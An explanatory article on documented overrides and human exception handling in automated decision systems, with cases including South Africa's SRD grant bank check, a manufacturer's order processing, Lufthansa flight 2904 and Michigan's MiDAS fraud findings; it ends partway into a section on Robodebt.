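# Documented overrides and human exception handling in software systems

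## What are exceptions, overrides and human exception handling?

Human exception handling is the process by which people find, decide, record and learn from cases that software cannot process correctly on its own. The software here is an automated decision system, which applies fixed rules or a model trained on past data to make decisions or to recommend decisions that people usually follow. An override occurs when an authorised person, called the operator, replaces, reverses or disregards the system's output in a particular case. A South African welfare grant, now the subject of a long court case, shows where each of these fits and what happens to people when one is missing.

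### The Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. It pays R370 a month (about US$23) to about 8.5 million people, according to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026). People can apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks for other income in bank accounts and in government databases, such as the tax and unemployment insurance records. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA manager, told May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, that SASSA sends the banks a file, and each bank adds up the money that came into the person's account that month and reports whether the total exceeded R624. If it did, SASSA refuses the grant. The check runs again every month.

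The total includes money regardless of what it was for. Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies at Wits University, give a hypothetical example in Daily Maverick of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for an aunt's funeral, applies for the grant, and is refused because of those deposits, with no chance to explain them. Something similar happened to Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, who had received the grant since 2021 and lost it in January 2023. She told the High Court in Pretoria that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

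Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. They classified some 230 deposits that had led respondents to fail the grant's bank check. In 51 cases the respondent was holding the money for somebody else, and only 31 deposits were pay for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and sometimes received payment through the respondent's account. The exact shares deserve some caution because the respondents reported their own income and the researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which is suing the government over the grant.

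The institute and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, went to court in 2023. Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025. Under his judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), "income" means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money to which the person has a legal right, so a funeral collection is neither. Twala declared the bank and database checks, the online-only rule and a ban on new evidence in appeals unconstitutional. The government appealed, which suspended his order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The Department of Social Development has since told Parliament that it cannot finalise its basic income support policy until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On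 Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

The government has a serious case for automated checks. Van Vrede says SASSA turned to the banks because the public databases were out of date, with tax records lagging by as much as 18 months, and had excluded many people who qualified. The National Treasury told the High Court that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably, and that without the bank check the state would pay people who do not need the grant. Before the appeal court, Herman van Eeden, counsel for SASSA and the Department of Social Development, said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis". He argued that relief awarded month by month needed fast verification, and that anyone wrongly excluded because of outdated data could appeal. Twala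 had agreed that public money needs safeguards and that a programme of this size invites abuse, but he found these particular safeguards unreasonable.

### Exceptions and errors

*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995), a study of order processing in a large company, defines exceptions as cases that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention. These include faulty or incomplete information, requests to depart from standard procedure, and situations the system was not designed to handle. The definition excludes ordinary manual work around a computer, such as printing reports or gathering input.

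This is broader than "error", which covers a wrong sum or an unemployment insurance record that still lists someone who left the scheme years ago. The funeral refusal can happen without any error. The money did arrive and the bank added it up correctly, but the total does not measure what the grant is meant to depend on. SASSA's early complaints procedure could not catch this. According to van Vrede, the call centre passed a disputed bank result to SASSA's IT department, which passed it to the bank's IT staff, who checked whether the program had made a mistake. A program that only adds up deposits seldom makes one, so Sibya could have complained every month and received the same answer.

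Programmers use "exception" more narrowly, for an event inside a running program, such as a missing file or a division by zero, that interrupts the normal sequence of instructions and transfers control to code written to handle it. Often no person has to do anything. A damaged bank file might raise such an exception, but a funeral deposit would not, because the program runs to its end normally.

Calling the funeral deposit an exception also assumes a view of the correct decision, which the parties dispute. The government reads "income" and "financial support" as including one-off payments and charity. It told the High Court that leaving out loans and substantial gifts could raise the cost by as much as R60 billion a year. If the government's reading is right, the software applied the rule to Sibya correctly, however harsh the outcome, and an official could help her only by departing from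 the rule. If Twala is right, the refusal was wrong. An official with the power to override would need to know which reading to follow.

An unanticipated case is a kind of exception that the designers did not foresee, so they prepared no rule or training data for it. Gifts hardly qualify, because the application form includes a question about gifts, donations and help from anyone. Payments to a church seamstress through her child's account may have qualified at the start. Once officials have seen a few such cases, they are no longer unanticipated, but they remain exceptions until someone changes the rule or steps in.

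### Where a person could step in

The remaining terms name different ways of dealing with a case like the funeral deposit, and they act at different moments.

| Term | Meaning | Where it would act in the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Passing a case from the system, or from a junior person, to someone with authority to decide it | After the bank reports more than R624, before SASSA refuses |
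| Safe default | What the system does while it waits for a person, chosen so that waiting does little harm | During the wait: SASSA might keep paying an existing recipient |
| Override | An authorised person's act that replaces, reverses or disregards the system's output in a particular case | An official accepts the explanation and disregards the bank's total for that applicant and month |
| Fallback | Another way of completing the task when the normal automated way fails | An official assesses the applicant's means from a declaration and papers |
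| Stop control | A means of halting the whole system, as opposed to changing one decision | SASSA suspends the bank check for everyone |
| Appeal | A request for review that the affected person makes after a decision | The applicant asks a tribunal to reconsider the refusal |

Escalation requires passing a case to someone with the authority to decide it. The complaints procedure that van Vrede described moved the case from one desk to another, but he mentions nobody along the way who had the authority to decide that a deposit was not income.

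Applicants can appeal a refusal, and the regulations provide for an independent tribunal. But the regulations also forbid appellants to submit anything that SASSA did not have at the time of the application, so they cannot explain the funeral money. According to Howson and colleagues, an appeal only reruns the same automated checks. Among their respondents who had applied under the current rules, 84% had appealed at least once and 5.3% had ever won. They had sought out people who were missing payments, which lowers the success rate. Even so, Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic judgment* that the institute's lawyers told the appeal court that 99% of appeals were refused. The department's director of social assistance appeals, John Mokoele, told The Citizen that better data validation had led the department to detect and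 exclude many applicants and appellants. The refusal rate could result from very accurate first decisions or from appeals that merely repeat the first decision, so it does not show which side is right.

The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow and did not oppose widening it. Twala thought a wider appeal would still leave applicants waiting too long. An override before the refusal would spare them the wait, which matters to someone who needs the money for food.

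SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026) reports that van Eeden told the appeal court that free call centres provide human intervention and that staff help people to apply at self-help kiosks. These fallbacks help a person who has no phone or cannot use the website, but they don't help with the funeral deposit if the application then goes through the same bank check. The regulations name two other ways to establish a person's means, a declaration by the applicant and a screening questionnaire, and an official could use either as a fallback when a bank result is disputed.

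The two organisations also asked the High Court, as an alternative remedy, to make SASSA disregard all bank results until it had repaired the check. That would have worked much like a stop control, protecting every applicant with a funeral to pay for but also letting through every applicant with an undeclared salary, unless another check caught them. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes an intervention, which changes the handling of a situation for a limited time and leaves the automated process able to resume, from an emergency stop, which ends the process. Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which changes the system itself. Rewriting the bank check to fit Twala's definition of income would be a reconfiguration, whereas overriding the result for Sibya in January 2023 would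 have left the check unchanged for the next person.

### The two senses of "documented"

An override can be documented in two senses. People can know from instructions, before they need the override, that it exists, who may use it, under what conditions and by what steps. The operator can also record each use. From here on, "documented override" means an override that is documented in both senses.

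For the funeral deposit, the instructions might allow officials to disregard money an applicant holds for others or has received for a burial, list the papers they can accept as proof, and set a deadline for the decision. The record would show the bank's total, the official's decision, the date, the official's name and a reason code, a short standard category explaining the override. SASSA already uses such codes for refusals, including "alternative_income_source_identified", and a code for overrides might be "money held for another person". With these records, SASSA could calculate its override rate, the share of the system's outputs that operators override, and identify which kinds of deposit repeatedly lead to overrides.

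A manual may describe a procedure whose use nobody logs, and a log may contain many overrides that only a few insiders knew they could request. Strong and Miller mention earlier research on engineers who learned to enter "incorrect" parameters so that a computer system would give them correct results. Their workaround succeeded without official instructions, but it would have misled anyone who later read the stored parameters.

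Written conditions also limit operators, who could otherwise override a check for any reason, including to favour a relative. Twala criticised the grant regulations for leaving officials to resolve conflicts between the bank check and the database checks, with no mechanism beyond a general preference for the bank's result. He called this unfettered discretion and held it impermissible where constitutional rights are at stake.

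### Three positions for the person

A person can approve every decision, monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, or receive only selected cases. Writers on AI often describe the approver as "in the loop" and the monitor as "on the loop". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) borrow the name "active moderation" for the arrangement in which people handle only the cases that the machine cannot handle reliably.

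Van Eeden's warning about paralysis is strongest when officials must approve every decision. If an official needed ten minutes a month for each of 15 million people, the work would take 2.5 million hours a month, or roughly 15,600 full-time officials. Many of them would probably agree with the computer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available information contradicts it.

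A monitor costs far less but sees far less of each case. An official watching monthly totals might notice a sudden jump in refusals but would have no way of noticing Sibya. Monitors may also have little power. Chiodo and colleagues use "trivial monitoring" for a set-up in which the person can only let the process run or halt it, in contrast to set-ups in which the person's answer shapes the result. In their example of a route planner, a driver who may only accept or reject one proposed route is a trivial monitor, a driver who picks from several routes makes the final choice, and a driver who works through destinations, times and stops with the machine influences the plan throughout. A grant official may likewise have buttons for "refuse" and "hold" but none for "this is not income".

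Sending only selected cases to a person can make human review manageable at scale, but how much it reduces the work depends on how narrow the selection is. About 6.5 million people on the grant system do not receive the grant. If all of them asked for a ten-minute review every month, SASSA would still need about 6,800 officials. A narrower rule might admit only people who failed only the bank check and can say what the deposit was for. The software cannot select these people from the bank's answer, which reports a total above R624 whether the money was wages or a burial collection. The applicant knows which it was, but the present rules provide no way to explain it.

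## Why can designers not anticipate every case?

SASSA could add a rule for burial collections, and another for money that an applicant holds for somebody else. Each rule would spare some applicants a wrong refusal, but philosophers of law have given several reasons to doubt that adding rules could spare them all, and control theory supplies a mathematical one. A field study at a manufacturer also found more ordinary causes, and everybody at the company already knew about many of the exceptions.

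### General rules and unforeseen cases

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. The legislator therefore writes a rule that holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. Aristotle attributed these failures to the variety of human action, not to the law or the legislator. His remedy was equity, a correction of the law in the particular case. Whoever makes the correction should decide as the legislator would have if present, and as he would have written the law if he had thought of the case. Aristotle compared such a decision to the lead ruler used by the masons of Lesbos, which bends to the shape of each stone.

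Aristotle gives no way of telling in advance which matters general statements will fail to cover correctly. Designers can also reply that if a law fails for lack of a qualification, they can add one. His test of what the legislator would have wanted helps only with cases the legislator missed. It may work for the church seamstress whose customers paid through her child's account, but it does not work for gifts. The application form asks about gifts, so an official who disregarded one would be rejecting the government's reading of the rule.

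Scholars dispute how much freedom Aristotle meant to give officials. On a common reading, judges may depart from the law whenever it produces injustice. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, finds this reading hard to reconcile with the *Rhetoric*, where arbitrators decide by equity and judges by law, and with the *Politics*, where Aristotle warns against changing laws lightly and would leave some errors uncorrected.

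The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why adding qualifications to a rule cannot settle every case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a pair of roller skates resembles a car in some respects and differs in others, so whoever applies the rule has to choose whether to count it as one. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". Guidelines on interpretation can reduce the doubt but cannot end it, because they too consist of general words.

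Hart had another argument, which does not depend on language. It therefore applies to software too, even though comparing a bank total with R624 always gives a definite answer without interpretation. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not fully decided what they want. When they banned vehicles, they chose quiet over cars and buses. They did not choose between quiet and a child's electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. A fixed definition of "vehicle" would settle the toy car as well, but it would do so, in Hart's phrase, "in the dark". Similarly, a programmer who defines income as total deposits settles how burial money is treated before anyone has asked whether it should count.

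Hart thought some subjects were more predictable than others. People can make a firm rule against killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because hardly anything outweighs the protection of life. They can also make a firm rule about which side of the road to drive on, because the choice matters little so long as everyone knows it. Where circumstances vary too much for a firm rule, legislators often set a broad standard, such as reasonable care or a fair rate, and leave an agency or a court to work out what it requires. By the same reasoning, unanticipated cases should be rare in a program that calculates loan interest and common in one that assesses whether people can support themselves.

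### Errors that designers accept

A rule can also give a bad result in a case that its wording clearly covers. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, imagined a passenger who falls asleep in a station late at night while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger has broken a rule against sleeping in the station, although the rule was meant to stop homeless people from living there. Fuller's better-known example was an army truck that a group of patriots wants to mount in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the passenger example because the passenger is certainly asleep, while people can argue about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle. Even a sleep detector that made no errors would report the passenger, just as an accurate bank check counted Buhle Sibya's burial money.

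*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes rules as generalisations that cover both too much and too little. A minimum driving age of sixteen stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless seventeen-year-olds to drive. Legislators foresee these errors when they choose the age, but accept them because a birth date is easier to check than responsibility. Better foresight would therefore not remove them. Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly may misfire later, in circumstances that nobody could have imagined when it was written.

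Schauer nevertheless defends keeping many imperfect rules. He thinks defenders of rules often overstate their usual argument, that predictability lets people plan, and he puts more weight on the mistakes officials make when they may depart from a rule. Police who could tap telephones without a court order might sometimes do good by it, but still do more harm overall than the strict rule does. Schauer would compare the mistakes caused by following the rule with those officials make when free to depart from it, by how often each occurs and how much harm it does. He does not expect the rule to do better every time, and the result depends on how good the particular officials' judgement is.

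His other reason is that rules divide power. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Congress may not apply a minimum of thirty-five instead, even if that would now serve the purpose better, because it has no authority to revise the Constitution on its own. Similarly, a grant official who is sure that the R624 limit is too low may be right and still have no authority to change it.

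An override need not abolish the rule. Schauer thinks American judges treat most legal rules as presumptions, which they follow unless they have a very strong reason not to. They quickly check for such a reason without reopening the whole question each time. An official could treat the bank check the same way, following it unless the applicant produced, say, an undertaker's receipt that matched the deposit.

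It may also matter whether a departure from a rule allows something or refuses it. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog to a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule seems to claim less authority than using the same rule to keep out bears and pigs. Schauer warns that this impression rests on a view about which misuses of official power are worse. That view is easy to defend for a welfare grant, because an official who disregards a deposit exempts one applicant from a rule, whereas an official who refuses a qualifying applicant takes away a payment on personal judgement alone.

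### How many cases can a controller handle?

W. Ross Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he modelled control mathematically as a game. One of *r* possible disturbances occurs, and the controller gives one of *c* possible responses. A table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response lists the outcomes. Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, so no outcome appears twice in a column.

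Under that assumption, an outcome can appear at most *c* times in the table, once in each column. The controller must produce an outcome for each of the *r* rows, so the number of different outcomes is at least *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three different outcomes will occur, and a controller needs nine responses to get the same good outcome every time. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Measured in logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. The proof depends only on how the table can be filled, so the law holds for any machine used as the controller.

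The assumption often fails, however. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller can sometimes manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances, although the law is commonly quoted as ruling this out. A bacterium can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Ashby gave a weaker version of the law for such situations, in which the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*k* × *c*) if each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column. A grant system needs only two final responses, paying and refusing, because each is correct for millions of people whose lives otherwise differ.

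The grant system lacks information. Ashby also showed that a controller cannot regulate better than its channel of communication allows. The bank's yes-or-no answer carries very little information, and an official who receives nothing else can decide the case no better than the program can. Sending the case to a person helps only if that person can learn what the deposit was for.

### Exceptions at a manufacturer

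Strong and Miller found that even cases designers know about can cause a great deal of work. They studied a large American manufacturer that built expensive electronic systems to order. The company handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with about 250 pieces of information. Its software was supposed to add the production details and pass each order to the factory with little help, but the company employed 100 order processors to check orders, correct them and keep them moving.

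The researchers interviewed managers, specialists and two expert order processors, watched the work for eight days, and used company records of about 1,000 orders. They counted an exception as major if it occurred in more than 15% of orders or took more than five minutes to handle, and found eight types.

| Exception | What happened | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Priority request | A salesperson asked for an order to jump the queue | Design errors, conflicting goals |
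| Administrative information | Address, credit or transport details were missing or wrong | Operating errors, conflicting goals |
| Technical information | The list of components was wrong or incomplete | Operating errors, conflicting goals |
| Configuration | The software could not fit the components together properly | Design errors, organisational change |
| Plant assignment | The software sent a component to the wrong factory | Organisational change |
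| Scheduling | The software chose a month, and a person had to choose the week | Organisational change |
| System transfer | The production computer did not accept the order | Operating errors |
| Changed order | The customer or salesperson altered the order after submitting it | Design errors, conflicting goals |

Every order needed some manual work, though this includes choosing a production week, which one could call an ordinary step that nobody had automated. Other exceptions were plainly software failures, such as assigning a component to the wrong factory, which happened in 25% to 50% of orders. Order processors caught most problems, and 92% of orders left the process with no exceptions. The other 8%, about 8,000 orders a year, caused trouble in the factory or at the customer's site, where some systems arrived late and others did not work because they had been misconfigured.

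Some exceptions came from operating errors. Salespeople often did not know enough about a complex product to list the right components, and order processors sometimes replaced one wrong factory with another. Organisational change caused bigger problems for the software. The program that assigned factories had worked when it was new, but the company had since opened some plants, merged others and changed its rules for dividing the work. Programmers had updated the list of plants, but applying the new rules required a major rewrite. Until that was done, order processors had to read every line of every order to find the mistakes. Their own habits could also become outdated, as when they kept making special checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problem had disappeared.

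Some exceptions that looked like design errors came from a disagreement inside the company. The software had no way to give an order priority, because official policy was first come, first served. But salespeople had good reasons to seek priority for impatient customers, as did order processors to look after large accounts, which they tracked using an unwritten list of important customers. Salespeople also submitted "soft" orders, with details missing or guessed, to meet their sales targets. The factory often accepted these, since it could start work without a delivery address and preferred some work to none.

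Managers had tried to end such practices by writing the official policies into the software. One control blocked changes to an order once the factory had scheduled it for the current month. Customers still changed their minds, and although their contracts forbade changes within 30 days of delivery, they could refuse to accept the goods. Order processors therefore still had to make the changes, but now they had to resubmit some revised orders as if they were new and repeat earlier work. A ban on incomplete orders would probably have failed too, because salespeople would have invented the missing details and corrected them later. The company had more success when it partly accommodated the practices. It added a code that marked an order as soft, so that the factory knew which details were unreliable, and it allowed up to 10% of orders to have priority.

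The study covers one process at one company in the 1990s. Its definition of a major exception also selected frequent or slow problems, most of which staff already knew well, so it cannot show how often unanticipated cases arise. It does show that a company can anticipate a problem and still need people to deal with it, as this one did with wrong factory assignments and impatient customers.

### When is a rule worth coding?

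An organisation may also leave a known exception to people because a rule would cost more than it saved. Suppose a rule costs 50,000 (in any currency) to build and maintain over its lifetime, and a person can handle each case for 20. The rule saves money only if it handles more than 50,000 / 20 = 2,500 cases. At the manufacturer, an exception in 1% of orders would arise 1,000 times a year, so the rule would have to last more than two and a half years to save money. If the exception arose in 25% of orders, or 25,000 times a year, the rule would recover its cost in about five weeks.

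A rule that settles only some of the cases it is meant for needs more cases to recover its cost. The break-even number of cases is the cost of the rule divided by the product of the manual cost per case and the share of cases the rule settles. That number is about 2,550 if the rule settles 98% of cases, about 2,630 at 95%, and 3,125 at 80%.

The manufacturer required a new program to handle at least 95% of cases before going into use. A program that assigned factories for its mid-sized products handled about 98%. For large products, which were complicated and sold in small numbers, the company accepted a program that handled only 80%. Management was unhappy, but Strong and Miller think the developers and order processors had made a sensible, if informal, judgement. The remaining orders were so unusual that rules for them would have been hard to write and harder to keep up to date.

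The calculation should also include the cost of wrong decisions. Suppose the rule gets two more cases in every hundred wrong than a person would, and each mistake costs 500 to correct. The mistakes cost an average of 10 per case, which halves the saving and raises the threshold from 2,500 to 5,000 cases. When the mistake is a refused welfare payment, much of the cost falls on the applicant. An agency that counts only its own staff time will therefore automate cases that it should have left to people. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often the case will recur, which nobody has for an unanticipated case.

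### Can better software remove exceptions?

Total quality management, which was popular when Strong and Miller wrote, treats most exceptions as faults in the process. Managers find the root cause of the most frequent or most costly exception, remove it, and move on to the next. This is good advice when software has fallen behind the organisation, and the manufacturer was already rewriting its factory and scheduling programs. However, rewrites tend to come late, because programmers have other work waiting and may not hear about the problem, and because a manual correction that works makes the repair seem less urgent. Priority orders are even harder to eliminate this way, because they arose from departments wanting different things rather than from a mistake that managers could trace and remove.

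The general-purpose AI models of 2026 present a more serious objection because they do not need a rule for each kind of case. A model can read an applicant's explanation of a burial collection, compare it with the purpose of the grant, and produce a sensible assessment even if nobody prepared it for burials. It can also apply the kind of broad standard that Hart thought legislators had to leave to officials and courts. Some lawyers already want judges to use this ability. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) describes proponents who consider language models "good enough" for judges to seriously consider trusting their help with interpretation.

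Older models could be very rigid. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models with 303 people in situations where following a stated policy would be unreasonable. The models almost always followed the policy, even when that meant not buying flour that cost one cent more than a friend's spending limit. People made exceptions more often, especially for small breaches. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. Whether the lower court had followed precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not.

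The case for keeping people involved should not depend on models being too literal, because these findings are poor evidence about current models and developers can reduce the rigidity. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* proposes further training on human judgements, and *From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes detailed instructions that encourage a model to consider a rule's purpose.

Models also change the economics of writing rules. If a model can handle an unusual case for 1 instead of 20, a rule that costs 50,000 to write saves money only above 50,000 cases, and many rules are no longer worth writing. If models also cut the cost of writing the rule to 5,000, the threshold falls to 5,000 cases. Either way, people handle fewer cases by hand.

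Missing facts remain a problem, because a model that receives only the bank's answer has no more information than a simpler program would. An AI agent could ask the applicant for an explanation and check it with the undertaker, but this would help only if SASSA would consider the explanation in its decision.

A model may also understand a case perfectly and still have no right to act on that understanding. One of the test cases in *From Literal to Liberal* concerns a shop that tells its assistant not to accept expired coupons under any circumstances. A polite customer explains that a family emergency prevented an earlier visit. Most people would sympathise, and a model can recognise why, but the shop decides which coupons to honour and has refused in advance. Its owner could let the model accept coupons up to a week late, or up to a certain value, and the model could then decide such cases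 alone. The owner might also prefer losing a few customers to having every customer learn which excuses work. This is the kind of choice about power that Schauer describes, and interpreting the rule better does not settle it.

A model also can't settle a disagreement between the people in charge. It could have explained to the manufacturer what sales and production each wanted and suggested a compromise, but someone with authority over both departments would still have had to accept it. In the South African case, a model could write a competent argument for either reading of "income", but the courts and the government have to decide which one applies.

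An agency can hand the work of deciding cases to a model more easily than it can hand over responsibility for the decisions. If a model wrongly disregards the bank check for thousands of applicants, SASSA officials will have to explain the payments to Parliament and decide whether to recover the money. If it wrongly refuses thousands of them, someone will need to restore those applicants' grants and answer for the delay. An agency can reasonably let a model settle many unusual cases within set limits, and those it settles correctly are no longer exceptions. But someone at the agency still has to set the limits and handle cases outside them.

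## What has happened when nobody could override the system?

SASSA can still pay a wrongly refused grant months later, though the applicant may have gone hungry in the meantime, but pilots landing an aircraft have only seconds to act. On 14 September 1993, the crew of Lufthansa flight 2904 lost about nine seconds at Warsaw because the software in their Airbus A320 kept most of the braking equipment locked until the sensors registered a landing.

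### Lufthansa flight 2904

An airliner slows down on a runway mainly with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and cut lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' air forward. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the designers of the A320 locked both until the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

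According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers could extend only if a load of at least 6,300 kg compressed the shock absorber on each main landing gear, or if the wheels on both sides were turning at the equivalent of more than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers depended only on the shock absorber condition. The designers thus assumed that an aircraft on a runway would quickly settle on both legs or spin up its wheels.

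The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and followed Lufthansa's advice to approach about 20 knots faster than usual. But a front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted to a tailwind. They came in fast, banking slightly to counter a crosswind, and touched down on only the right wheels, 770 m along the flooded 2,800 m runway. The engineer Clive Leyman (1996) estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 152 knots the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both shock absorbers takes at least 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 for each. The wheel-speed condition failed too, because the tyres slid on the water instead of spinning up.

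The pilot flying first tried the wheel brakes, which have their own wheel-speed condition, and asked the other pilot to help. Four seconds after first contact, the crew pulled the reverser levers to full, without effect. The left wheels touched down five seconds later, after the aircraft had covered another 412 m. The investigators found that even in an emergency "the crew is unable to override the lock-out" on spoilers and reversers. The crew could bypass the wheel-brake condition by switching off the anti-skid system, but this would probably have achieved little because the tyres were already sliding. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

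The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The crew had landed too fast, too far along the runway and with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although they could have climbed away and tried again. Leyman spread the responsibility more evenly. He calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop. Without the braking delay, and with everything else unchanged, it would have needed 2,745 m and stopped just before the end of the runway. But it would also have stopped in time if the crew had kept within the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual (2,225 m), or if the tyres had not been sliding (about 2,350 m).

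The commission recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the software's conditions. Such a control would bring back some of the danger the lock was meant to prevent, since a crew might use it in the air. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa and Airbus found other remedies. Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, and Airbus changed the software so that the aircraft lost some of its lift immediately on touchdown. Both changes made the lock more likely to release in time, but neither let pilots override it. That may be better than an override when an operator has only a few seconds to notice the problem, work out its cause and respond. The larger A330 and A340 use a different trigger, one main leg plus the nose leg, and at Warsaw the nose wheel touched the runway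 six seconds before the left wheels.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had time to check each case before it acted, but chose not to. In 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. The state was short of money, and its auditor was pressing the agency to do better. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), a science and technology policy programme.

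Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93% of the findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The design relied on the agency's data to establish fraud. But fraud normally means deceiving the agency on purpose, and records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as an employer's mistake or a form that the claimant misread, so someone has to ask why they disagree.

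Michigan later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the conclusions of its automated unemployment claims system, and that the system had made matters worse by automatically adding large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Claimants had a right to appeal, but many could not use it in time. The state auditor found in April 2016 that the unemployment agency had not properly notified the people it accused of fraud in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

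Open Minds also gives an error rate of 92%, but this comes from appeals, only 8% of which ended with a finding of fraud. That rate could be too high, because innocent people may be more likely to appeal than guilty ones. The agency's own figure of 93% does not depend on who appealed, though it comes from an initial review and may not hold for every case. Even if the true error rate were half that, almost half of the accusations would still have been false. Open Minds reports that at least 20,000 people were wrongly accused, while a news report in the AI Incident Database says the state acknowledged that about 40,000 people were accused without human supervision.

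The state seized wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process to collect the money, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Bridge Michigan reporters found a woman near Detroit who had declared bankruptcy, and an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas after the state told him he owed $13,000.

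An override eventually came in early 2017, when the agency settled a federal lawsuit brought on behalf of the United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several of the accused. It agreed to review cases and reverse the findings where warranted. By then some people had been fighting the accusations for years. The state continued to resist claims for damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs in a second lawsuit could receive money, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. That October the Attorney General agreed to pay $20 million. Only people who first lost money or property on or after 9 March 2015 could claim. There were about 8,100 of them, so if everyone claimed, they would receive less than $2,500 each on average before legal fees. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. A month earlier, in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either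 resolved or addressed* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still promising to replace its "antiquated" technology.

Checking the cases beforehand would have cost little by comparison. If an employee had spent half an hour on each of 50,000 cases that MiDAS had selected, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about seven full-time employees over the 23 months. Some cases would have taken longer, and some employees would have approved the computer's findings without checking them. But the agency had paid for a $52 million system, and warnings of administrative paralysis like van Eeden's in South Africa would have been hard to defend for a caseload of this size.

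### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also removed people from a process for checking welfare payments. The Department of Human Services had long compared what recipients reported earning with what employers reported to the tax office, and compliance officers looked into the differences. The department took people out of this process so that it could begin as many cases in a week as it previously had in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reported that the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week shortly before Christmas 2016.

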